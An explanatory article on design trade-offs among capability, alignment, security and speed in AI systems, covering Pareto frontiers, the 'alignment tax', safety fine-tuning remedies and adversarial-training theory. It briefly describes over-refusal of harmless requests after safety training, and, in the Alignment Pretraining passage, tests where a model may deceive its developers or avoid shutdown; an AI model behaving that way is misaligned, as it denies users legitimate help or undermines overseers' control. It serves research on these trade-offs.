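# Trade-offs among security, capability, speed and alignment in designing AI systems

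## The four goals and what a trade-off between them means

An AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent that carries out office work, consists of a trained model and the software around it. The people who build one want it to do useful work (capability), behave as they intend (alignment), withstand attackers (security) and be quick (speed). Improving one of these often makes another worse. A filter that stops more attacks may also turn away honest customers, and a longer round of testing delays the product.

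Capability is how well a system performs the tasks people want done. Alignment is how closely its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. A system can fail on either one alone, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of each. An agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. A more capable system would make fewer mistakes of this kind. A misaligned system might give confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though it has, in some sense, the information that they are wrong. More capability can make this misalignment worse, because people find the wrong answers harder to catch.

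Security is protection against people who would attack, misuse or steal the system. Much of the work concerns misuse through the system's normal interface, such as a hacker asking a model for help in attacking critical infrastructure. Developers respond by training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and restricting who may use it. Theft requires other defences, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Protection against such theft is called weight security. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from theft, and use "security" mainly for defence against theft. The hacker's request also exposes a gap in the definition of alignment, because a model that obeys it does what the user intends but goes against what the developer intends.

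Speed also has two senses. Response speed is how quickly and cheaply a finished system answers or acts, and development pace is how quickly an organisation trains, tests and releases new models. Having a second model check every answer before the user sees it lowers response speed. Six weeks of testing before release slows the development pace but doesn't affect response speed.

### Dominated designs and the Pareto frontier

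Suppose a developer has five candidate designs for the same product, with these invented scores:

| Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeed | Weeks of testing before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 92% | 30% | 2 |
| B | 85% | 18% | 4 |
| C | 80% | 4% | 6 |
| D | 78% | 20% | 5 |
| E | 80% | 9% | 8 |

Design D is not worth shipping, because B completes more tasks, stops more attacks and takes a week less. E is not worth shipping either, because C completes as many tasks, lets through fewer than half as many attacks and is ready two weeks sooner. In the terms of multicriteria optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with conflicting goals, B dominates D and C dominates E. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, a set of university lecture notes by Emmerich and Deutz (2024), defines one solution as dominating another if it is better on at least one criterion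 and no worse on any other. In their example, a car buyer who cares only about price and top speed can rule out a limousine that costs more than a BMW and is slower, but can't use dominance to choose between a cheap Beetle and a fast Ferrari.

Let zᵢ(x) be the score of design x on goal i, with higher scores better (so attacks and weeks count as negative numbers). A design x* is efficient if no available design x has zᵢ(x) ≥ zᵢ(x*) for every goal i and zⱼ(x) > zⱼ(x*) for at least one goal j. The efficient designs make up the Pareto frontier, named after the Italian economist and engineer Vilfredo Pareto. Here they are A, B and C, and moving from one to another always worsens the score on at least one goal. Going from A to B cuts successful attacks by 12 percentage points, but lowers task success by 7 points and adds two weeks. Going from B to C cuts attacks by another 14 points, but lowers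 task success by another 5 points and adds two more weeks.

So, on these figures, a developer who ships D is mistaken to say it faces a hard trade-off between security and capability. But the table has no column for alignment, and Emmerich and Deutz point out that an extra goal never removes a design from the frontier and may add new ones. If D turned out to behave much more faithfully than B when nobody was watching, D would join the frontier, and switching to B would mean giving up some alignment. D would also join the frontier if B became unavailable, say because it needed chips that the developer could not buy.

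New techniques can add better designs to the table. A sixth design with 90 percent task success, 4 percent successful attacks and four weeks of testing would dominate both B and C, but not A, which is still quicker to test and slightly more capable. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes this kind of progress, which pushes the frontier outward, from a decision to give up more usefulness for safety with existing techniques. Engineers can make that progress, but the decision depends on what the developer, or somebody with power over the developer, is willing to give up.

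### Choosing a point on the frontier

Dominance leaves the developer with A, B and C and no way to decide among them. One standard method is the weighted sum. The developer gives each goal a weight, adds up the weighted scores and takes the design with the highest total:

score = w₁ × task success − w₂ × successful attacks − w₃ × testing time

The weights work as exchange rates. If w₁ and w₂ are equal, a gain of one percentage point in task success offsets a rise of one percentage point in attacks. The next table shows the totals for three ways of filling in the formula.

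| Design | All weights 1, testing in weeks | Attacks at weight ½, testing in weeks | All weights 1, testing in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | **75** | **48** |
| B | 63 | 72 | 39 |
| C | **70** | 72 | 34 |
| D | 53 | 63 | 23 |
| E | 63 | 67.5 | 15 |

With all weights at 1, the developer gets C. Halving the weight on attacks gives A, as expected. More troublingly, the last column shows that entering the testing time in days, with every weight back at 1, changes the choice from the most secure design to the least secure. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a paper on planning software at a food-delivery company, makes the general complaint that weights are hard to interpret because scales and units affect the decision.

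The other standard method is to maximise one goal subject to limits on the rest, which textbooks call the ε-constraint method. Suppose the developer wants the highest task success among designs where at most 20 percent of attacks succeed and testing takes at most five weeks. The attack limit rules out A, and the time limit rules out C and E. Of the remaining two, B has higher task success than D, so the developer ships B.

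No choice of weights would have selected B. The average of A and C is 86 percent task success, 17 percent successful attacks and four weeks, which is slightly better than B on the first two and equal on the third. Whatever the weights, the average of A's and C's totals is therefore at least as high as B's total, so at least one of them scores as high as B. (If only testing time counts, A scores highest.) B is still efficient, because the average of A and C is not a design anyone can ship. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (2024) states that weighted sums can reach every efficient solution in convex problems. Convexity means, roughly, that for any two available designs there is another at least as good as their average. A developer choosing from a short list of finished designs has no reason to expect that.

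Limits have their own defects. A design gets no credit for doing better than required, so with a limit of 20 percent, C's 4 percent attack rate counts no more than a rate of 20 percent would. Limits can also rule out every design. If the developer allows at most 10 percent successful attacks and at most five weeks, no design in the table qualifies, and the developer must relax a limit or ship nothing. Limits can also leave ties. If they are 10 percent and eight weeks, C and E both qualify with 80 percent task success, and the developer has to compare the other columns to see that E is worse.

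Either way, somebody has to supply numbers that are not in the table. Both kinds of number are value judgements, since a weight is how much one goal is worth in terms of another and a limit is how much of something is too much. Organisations mix the two methods, often without writing the weights down.

### The alignment tax

In AI safety, the alignment tax, sometimes called the safety tax, is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Wiktionary's entry on *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and later posted as *AI alignment landscape*. Christiano used it for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants and one that is simply competent. He credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In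 *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) had argued that an aligned system would need extra code and testing, and that its builders could not always use the fastest methods.

The tax can in principle fall anywhere between two extremes described on LessWrong's *Alignment tax* page. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the only options are to deploy an unaligned system or none at all.

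In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the disadvantages of aligning a model, which he called taxes, into lost performance, money and effort spent on development, and delay before release. He proposed measuring lost performance by how much extra computation the aligned model needs when answering to match the score it had before alignment. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 percent, though by his own definition it should be 30, since the model would have made one of the four attempts anyway. Using the extra computation trades a loss of capability for slower responses. Delay before release can shrink with practice. The alignment training for GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and by the time Leike wrote,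 his team could produce a fairly good model in three. He did not expect such savings to last, because more capable models will need different methods.

The AI safety researcher David Krueger said in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023) that he hated the term because it assumes that "you can pay the tax and then your system is aligned". He argued that many of the costs are about assurance, or knowing that the system is safe. His main example was keeping a human in the loop. An AI might take the next step in milliseconds, whereas organisations now spend weeks discussing results and deciding what to do.

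Extra weeks of testing can give developers more assurance about a system without changing the system itself. Suppose testers try 100 attacks and none of them works. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 3 percent. After 3,000 failed attacks in a row, that upper limit falls to about 0.1 percent. These limits apply only to the sort of attack the testers thought of, and real attackers may try much harder. For this reason, Shah and colleagues would give their own testers an unfair advantage, such as full knowledge of the defences.

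Krueger's objection is partly about what the term "alignment tax" counts, and on that point the term can be defended. Yudkowsky counted extra testing from the start, and Leike's delay before release includes human evaluation of the model. Krueger's complaint about the metaphor still holds. Taxpayers know when they have paid what they owe, but a developer can spend all the time and money it has and still not know whether its system is aligned.

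### Where the conflicts come from

Much of the conflict arises because the same weights produce a model's useful skills, its dangerous skills and the way it behaves, so training that changes one can disturb the others. Shah and colleagues write that researchers have so far been unable to remove a dangerous ability completely, and that doing so might damage too many beneficial uses to be practical.

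Developers therefore also try to detect bad requests, though detection is imperfect. A safeguard classifier is a separate model or probe that checks requests and answers, and blocks or reroutes those it rates as dangerous. It typically estimates the probability of harm, and the developer chooses the threshold at which blocking starts. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more harmless requests, known as false positives.

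Restricting access also has drawbacks. Denying an agent permission to send email prevents it from leaking a company's secrets that way, but also from answering customers by email. Similarly, letting fewer employees copy the weights makes both theft and research harder. Engineering can help with this, and Shah and colleagues suggest interfaces that let researchers do their normal work without direct access to the weights.

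The last source of conflict is time. Testing takes weeks, and a developer with a competitor close behind may feel unable to spare them.

The goals do not always conflict. A company will not hand its payroll to an assistant that a stranger's email can hijack, so better security makes the assistant more useful. Alignment training can also make a model more useful. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training, which were hard to steer. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further, arguing that a large alignment tax on advanced AI looks increasingly unlikely. It reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, of whom about 65 percent disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. That result is evidence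 of opinion in the field, not of the size of the tax. Krueger objects that talk of negative taxes leaves out several of the trade-offs, including assurance. The two positions are compatible: training can make a model both more obliging and more useful while checking it still takes months.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the goals will converge as models act more independently, because an unsafe agent will be of little use. But it warns that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than the technology changes, so they cannot be relied on alone to make AI safe.

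## What safety training does to a model's abilities

Developers usually train a model for safety after it has learnt most of what it can do. They first train it to predict huge amounts of text, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that the model's useful skills depend on, so a change that makes refusals more likely can also change how the model solves an equation. The safety examples contain no equations, so training on them won't correct this.

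*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the alignment tax to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training. The paper adds that poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals and quirks of the tests can also contribute.

### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure of the tax, which Sun and colleagues use, is a difference between two test scores:

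tax = Φ(θ₀) − Φ(θ₁)

Here θ₀ is the model's weights before safety training, θ₁ is the weights after it, and Φ is the score on a set of general tests. If a model averages 58 percent before and 55 percent after, the tax is 3 points. If its score rises to 60 percent instead, the tax is −2, which means safety training made the model more capable. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, uses the same difference but counts any gain as zero tax.

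The formula leaves out time and money, and it measures only the abilities that the tests cover. A maths test will not show that a model has begun to refuse a nurse's questions about overdoses. The result also depends on the starting model, θ₀. In many experiments this is a public chat model that has already had some safety training from its developer, so the formula measures only the ability lost through further safety training.

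### The conflict in a single training step

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Let one loss measure safety and another measure capability. The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Call the safety gradient s and the capability gradient c. A safety step of size h moves the weights against the safety gradient:

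change in weights = −h s

For a small step, the change in the capability loss is approximately the dot product of the capability gradient with that move:

change in capability loss ≈ c · (−h s) = −h (s · c)

The step lowers both losses if s · c is positive, leaves capability unchanged if it is zero, and makes the model safer but less capable if it is negative.

For example, a model might have only two weights, with s = (1, −1), c = (0.2, 0.8) and h = 0.1. The dot product s · c is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the capability loss rises by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The safety loss falls by h (s · s) = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

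Projection removes the conflict by subtracting from s the part that lies along c:

s′ = s − [(s · c) / (c · c)] c = (1, −1) + (0.6 / 0.68)(0.2, 0.8) ≈ (1.18, −0.29)

The dot product of s′ and c is zero, so to first order a step along −s′ doesn't change capability. But the safety loss now falls by only 0.1 × (1.18 + 0.29), or about 0.147, which is 26 percent less than with the original step. In general, the share of the safety gain lost is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which here is about 121 degrees. That share ranges from zero when the gradients are at right angles to 100 percent when they are exactly opposite and s′ is zero.

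This gives a local test for whether a model is on the Pareto frontier. As long as s′ is not zero, the developer can find a small step that makes the model safer without reducing capability to first order, and changing the step's direction slightly would improve both. The model is therefore not yet on the frontier, and any capability it loses in the next step is due to the training method. If neither gradient is zero, only exactly opposite gradients rule out a step that improves both.

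This holds only near the starting point, because the gradients change direction over thousands of training steps. A model that has trained for a long time on general text may also have a capability gradient close to zero. The damage then comes from the curvature of the loss, which the dot product does not measure.

### From chat assistants to reasoning models

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) with the first study of the safety tax. The earlier paper tested mild methods, such as a prompt that shows the model how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant behaves, and found that they did not compromise the performance of large models.

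*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (individual weights) to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, InstructGPT's scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation fell. Following a request and translating a sentence are different abilities, so a model can get better at one and worse at the other. Mixing pretraining text back into the fine-tuning reduced the losses, though Sun and colleagues point out that this takes more computation.

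*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lin and colleagues had similar findings. Training on human feedback made models somewhat worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and merging the weights of different models was the best remedy. The survey traces the general trade-off back to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to resist adversarial noise.

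The largest recorded losses of ability from safety training are in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning training made models less safe, and that safety training then restored the safety but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. They compared two safety datasets. SafeChain has about 40,000 examples with long reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. DirectRefusal has about 1,000 examples, each with a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal. DirectRefusal restored more safety but lowered accuracy more.

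Xie and colleagues tried DirectRefusal on s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model derived from Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Model | Average on four reasoning tests | Harmful requests handled safely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2% | 82.8% |
| s1.1-7B, after reasoning training | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| s1.1-7B, after DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| s1.1-7B, after reworded DirectRefusal | 48.7% | 96.3% |

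By the formula, the model lost 39.3 points after training on DirectRefusal. Its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 81.4 to 10.2 percent. The model had probably learned to think briefly from DirectRefusal's thousand examples, rather than lost that much mathematical ability. For the last row, Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B reword the examples before training on them, and its maths score was then 65.6 percent. The model trained on the original DirectRefusal examples also refused about half of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, whereas the original s1.1-7B refused none.

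The amount of data mattered too. As Xie and colleagues raised the number of original examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent. In a separate run with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0 percent when none were reworded to 66.4 percent when all were. Just ten DirectRefusal examples were enough to bring safe responses to 89.3 percent, so most of the thousand examples added little safety.

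### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Some remedies restrict the direction in which training may move the weights. Sun and colleagues apply the projection from the worked example to real models. They compute capability gradients from 100 to 200 general examples for each ability they want to protect, then remove the part of every safety step that overlaps with those gradients. They recompute the gradients regularly because the gradients go out of date as the weights move. The projection also removes helpful overlap, so it loses the improvement that an ordinary safety step would sometimes have made to a protected ability.

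Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the outputs of each layer instead. A layer with weight matrix W turns inputs K into outputs WK. If K holds the inputs that occur during general tasks, and training changes W only by a matrix Δ for which ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and the layer treats those inputs exactly as before. Suppose that general tasks only ever activate the first of a layer's two inputs. Training can then change the weights on the second input as much as it likes. Real layers seldom have completely unused directions, so Niu and colleagues treat directions with very little activity as unused, which makes the protection approximate. They also drop the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Developers use that penalty partly to prevent over-optimisation of the reward,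 but it also pulls the model back towards its unsafe starting point.

Another approach is to choose training targets that require smaller changes to the model. Rewording the safety examples does this, and *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using no fixed answers. The model writes its own response to a request. A frozen copy of the same model, with an extra instruction to refuse harmful requests, then reads that response and gives its own probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). For harmless requests, the instruction asks for helpfulness instead. Training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy, so it changes little where the two already agree. On harmful requests, they differ most in the first ten tokens or so, where the model commits to answering or refusing.

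In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) limit safety training to a small set of tokens. They first find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and add it to a copy of the model, which then refuses nearly everything. They compare the copy with the original to pick the 50 tokens that adding the direction favours most, such as "sorry" or "illegal". The model then trains on 100 harmful requests to match the copy's probabilities for those tokens. The loss ignores all other tokens, although the model still uses the same weights to produce them. *SAVeR²* starts with a warm-up on safety reasoning, then uses more conventional reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

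In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervene much earlier in training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and added synthetic documents, amounting to about 1 percent of the data, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. In their test, the model chooses between two actions, one of which involves something like deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. This is closer to a test of alignment than the other papers' tests, which mostly measure refusals of harmful requests and so are more relevant to misuse.

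The table gives plain averages of the scores in each paper. The last row compares two models trained separately, one without the added documents and one with them.

| Remedy | Models | Safety measure | Safety, before → after | General ability, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient projection (Sun and colleagues) | 2 | Safety score | 59.2 → 83.9 | 53.1 → 51.5 |
| Null-space constraint (Niu and colleagues) | 2 | Successful attacks | 9.2% → 3.2% | 51.2 → 51.1 |
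| Reworded examples (Xie and colleagues) | 2 | Safe responses | 33.0% → 95.1% | 63.1 → 54.4 |
| Training on own responses (Fu and colleagues) | 5 | Safety score | 67.2 → 89.7 | 68.3 → 67.9 |
| Loss on 50 tokens (Li and colleagues) | 4 | Successful attacks | 4.1% → 2.5% | 67.0 → 66.7 |
| Documents in pretraining (Tice and colleagues) | 1 pair | Misaligned choices | 34% → 9% | 49 → 45 |

Comparisons within a paper are safer than comparisons between papers, so the rows are not a ranking. The papers use different tests, and even the same test can give very different results. Before any safety training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 74.8 percent on a collection of maths problems in Niu and colleagues' set-up and 24.8 percent on a subset of those problems in Li and colleagues'.

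Sun and colleagues report that adding projection to the safety training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raises its "average gain" from 34.0 to 42.7 percent. That figure averages percentage changes over ten tests, and about 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points come from one test of obscure facts, on which the model scored 3.3 percent before safety training, 0.5 percent after ordinary training and 3.0 percent after training with projection. Plain averages, which are more informative, show that general ability across both models fell by 5.7 points with ordinary training and 1.7 with projection, while safety was almost the same. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Qwen model did slightly worse with projection than with ordinary training. Projection also lengthened a training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so in Leike's terms it turned some of the lost performance into a development cost.

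The null-space result is less certain. Li and colleagues re-ran the method on four models and found a clear safety gain on only one. On the other three, the rate of successful attacks stayed level or rose slightly. They may not have tuned a rival's method well, and these models already resisted most attacks, which left little room for improvement. Still, a method that barely changes a model will cause little loss of ability, so a small loss is evidence of a good method only if safety also improves. The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' own method on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the rate of successful attacks fell only from 3.75 to 3.54 percent.

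Fu and colleagues have the strongest evidence of a large safety gain with almost no loss in reasoning. With their method, reasoning scores fell by 0.4 points on average, rising in two of the five models and falling in three. The average drop was 3.5 points when models trained on fixed answers they had written themselves, and 4.5 points when they trained on answers from a larger outside model. But on one set of harmless requests, the five models went from refusing at most 0.5 percent before training with Fu and colleagues' method to refusing between 8 and 21 percent afterwards. An attack in which a second model keeps revising its prompts also still succeeded in 13 to 34 percent of attempts.

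Tice and colleagues describe a fall from 49 to 45 percent as a minimal tax, which understates it. The models lost 11 points on an easy science test and almost none on following instructions. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining lowered scores by about 2 points. Misaligned choices also fell, from 40 to 6 percent, on questions for which the training data had no matching documents, so the models had learnt more than the answers to a particular test.

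### Is the tax inherent?

Large losses of ability from safety training look avoidable. The clearest case is another run by Xie and colleagues, who trained s1.1-7B with QLoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. With reworded examples, safe responses rose from 38.3 to 98.7 percent and the reasoning average rose from 57.8 to 59.2. Training on the original examples left every refusal score unchanged, so it probably had no effect on the model. The gain in reasoning is small enough to be noise, but the 39-point loss was gone.

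One reason may be that the models could already refuse. Ten examples could not have taught s1.1-7B what counts as harmful, but they could bring out what it had already learnt. Li and colleagues also state that their method presumes a model that can already refuse. Teaching a model a new standard of behaviour might weaken its abilities much more, and the refusal experiments do not test that.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. Strong reasoning and safety can therefore coexist, but safety training may still have weakened these models' reasoning, since nobody knows how well they would have reasoned without it. The same paper warns that further training, and training on another model's outputs, may erode safety.

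Wang and colleagues define the tax as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" bring, and conclude that a slight cost remains even after mitigation. Their survey covers papers up to June 2025, before most of these remedies appeared, and "inevitably" is hard to reconcile with the models that improved. But the remedies still involve trade-offs. When Niu and colleagues protected more general examples, ability improved and safety declined. When Li and colleagues changed how their loss scales the 50 probabilities, successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 1.5 to 0.2 percent and general ability dropped by 3 points. Each result shows the trade-off within one method on one model. A better method could achieve a better combination of safety and ability, as Fu and colleagues' does compared with training on fixed answers.

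Some conflict between safety and ability will remain however much training methods improve. A locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question in the same words, and if the model knows nothing else about them, it must help both or neither. The maths and science tests in these papers contain few such questions, so a model can score as well on them after safety training as it did before and still be less helpful to locksmiths.

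### From small open models to frontier models

The models in these remedy experiments have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and Tice and colleagues describe theirs as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest in commercial use. Within this range, the tax tends to shrink as models grow. On the three reasoning tests that Xie and colleagues gave to both sizes of s1.1, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 47 points with DirectRefusal and the 32-billion one lost 26. In Fu and colleagues' experiments with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, training on fixed, self-written answers lowered scores by 7.4 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.6 at 1.7 billion and 0.7 at 8 billion. This agrees with what Askell and colleagues found for large models in 2021. With reworded examples, however, both sizes of s1.1 lost about 9 points.

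Frontier developers also have options that most of these researchers lacked. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to safety training that follows reasoning training. A developer that controls the whole process can mix safety examples with maths and programming from the start, and can test many mixtures before choosing one. These options make a drop of 20 or 40 points a poor guide to how much ability a frontier model loses.

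A small loss in ability is harder to rule out than a large one. Most of the tests use short questions, but customers increasingly pay for agents that work for hours, and a slight tendency to stop early or refuse a step could matter more in long tasks. Frontier developers also use safety training for more than teaching refusals. Tice and colleagues could not test tool use or long tasks because their models were too weak, and the cost of pretraining kept them from repeating runs to see how much scores vary by chance. They also left out several training methods that frontier developers commonly use. Measuring the loss in a frontier model would require its scores from before safety training, but outsiders normally see only the finished model.

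## Why training against attacks can lower ordinary accuracy

A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request may still answer it when an attacker disguises it. Developers can respond by training the model on disguised requests too, a method called adversarial training. Researchers developed this method on image classifiers and found that it often made them less accurate on unaltered images.

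An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model err. For example, a classifier may confidently label a photograph of a dog as a cat after a change that can be too faint for people to see. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly whichever permitted alteration an attacker chooses. Usually, an alteration is permitted if it changes no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Since the attacker may also change nothing, robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy.

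Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over permitted a of L(x + a, y; θ) ]

Here x is the input, y its correct label, a the alteration and θ the model's weights. At each step, the training program searches for the alteration that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input.

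### A task where no classifier can have both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which the two accuracies provably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier sees one strong feature and n weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, xₙ₊₁ = ηy + noise, with a standard deviation of 1

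Suppose p is 0.95, n is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The strong feature is right 95 percent of the time. Each weak feature has the right sign only about 51 percent of the time, because the noise is much larger than the signal. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The expected value of the average is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the average has the right sign 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier trained for standard accuracy alone will therefore rely on the weak features.

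An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1. But the attacker can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes the average of the weak features wrong 99.9 percent of the time. Using many weak features improves accuracy because their small pieces of evidence add up, but it reduces robustness because the attacker's small shifts add up too.

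The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If standard accuracy is at least 1 − d and the attacker can shift each feature by at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ d × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the fraction is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A classifier with 99 percent standard accuracy has d = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19 percent. If its standard accuracy is 96 percent, its robust accuracy is at most 76 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95 percent standard and robust accuracy.

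The factor of 19 comes from inputs that the classifier can't tell apart. When an attacker flips the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like an unattacked input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. The strong feature is right in 95 percent of inputs and wrong in 5 percent, so accuracy under attack can be at most 19 times the ordinary error rate.

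A better training step could avoid many of the gradient conflicts in the previous section, but neither a better step nor unlimited data removes this trade-off. Training only determines which point a classifier reaches on the frontier between standard and robust accuracy. For one common type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives over 99 percent standard accuracy and under 1 percent robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both.

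In experiments on real image collections, standard accuracy also fell as the attacks used in training got stronger. But with very few training images, adversarial training sometimes raised standard accuracy, because the altered images served as extra data.

### One weight for two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors that a classifier makes under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that it gets wrong anyway. Boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted alteration can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

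loss = L(f(x), y) + β × max over permitted x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second compares the model's output f(x) with its output on the worst altered version x′, and penalises any difference, whether or not the label is right. The whole conflict now sits in the weight β (the paper writes it as 1/λ), which works as an exchange rate like the weights in the weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues trained the same network with ten values of β on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Five of the results were:

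| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 increased robust accuracy by about 11 points and lowered standard accuracy by less than 2, but raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 1 point and lowered standard accuracy by about 2. The loss also depends on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1 to 95.7 percent and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

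### Separated classes and scarce data

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues relies on overlapping classes, in which noise can give any combination of features to either label. Zhang and colleagues give an example without this overlap, in which two classes alternate in strips along a line and each strip is only as wide as the distance an attacker can move a point. A classifier that labels every point correctly is wrong on every point under attack, whereas one that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

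In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, however, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the classes in real image collections are well separated. They measured how far each image in four standard collections is from the nearest image of another class, where distance means the largest difference in any one pixel. In CIFAR-10 the closest pair is 0.21 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack may change a pixel by at most 0.031. After they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, the gap was at least three times the size of the attack in every collection.

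If different classes are always more than twice as far apart as an attacker can move an image, there is a classifier that labels every image correctly, even under attack. Suppose that the classes are at least 2r apart and the classifier picks the nearest class. An image moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classification is "not intrinsic".

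That proves such a classifier exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can train it. The nearest-class rule needs the distance to every possible picture of a dog, and a training set holds only a sample of them. In their experiments, an adversarially trained network labelled 99.8 percent of CIFAR-10's training images correctly but only 83.5 percent of its test images, while an ordinarily trained network labelled 93.8 percent of the test images correctly. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 50 points lower on test images than on training images.

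Yang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to poor generalisation, which they partly corrected by adding dropout to TRADES. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On a collection of house-number photographs, with β at 3, it raised standard accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. Because both improved, the version without dropout was a dominated design. Ordinary training with dropout still had higher standard accuracy, at 96.7 percent.

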